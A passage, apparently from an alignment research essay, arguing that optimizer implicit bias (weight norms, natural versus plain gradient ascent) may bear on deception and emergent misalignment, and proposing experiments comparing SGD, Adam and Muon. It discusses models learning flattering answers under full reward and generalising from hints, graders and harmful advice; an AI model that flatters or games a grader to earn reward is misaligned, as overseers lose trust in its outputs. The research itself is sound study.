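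Some alignment researchers doubt that existing work on implicit bias can help with deception. The known biases concern norms, margins, ranks and curvature, whereas deception is a pattern of behaviour that depends on what a model represents about its situation, and no theorem connects the two. These researchers would rather measure directly how language models generalise from narrow training signals, and test the effects of any change to the training process.

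The objection is right about the theorems, since a small spectral norm is not a reason to expect honesty. But the work on emergent misalignment suggests one way to connect weight norms to behaviour. Turner and colleagues first identified two solutions by their behaviour, then compared their norms and stability. Researchers can infer behaviour from a bias towards small weight changes once they know which behaviours a small change can produce in a particular pretrained model.

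The experiments on hints, graders and harmful advice varied the data, the reward or the stage of training, but not the optimizer. The three-answer example shows that the optimizer could matter. If A is the correct answer with flattery and B is the correct answer without it, natural gradient ascent keeps B at 14% and plain gradient ascent eliminates it, although both methods earn full reward. Researchers could test whether SGD, Adam and Muon differ similarly by fine-tuning the same model with each until the rewards match, then checking whether the resulting traits vary more between optimizers than between random seeds.
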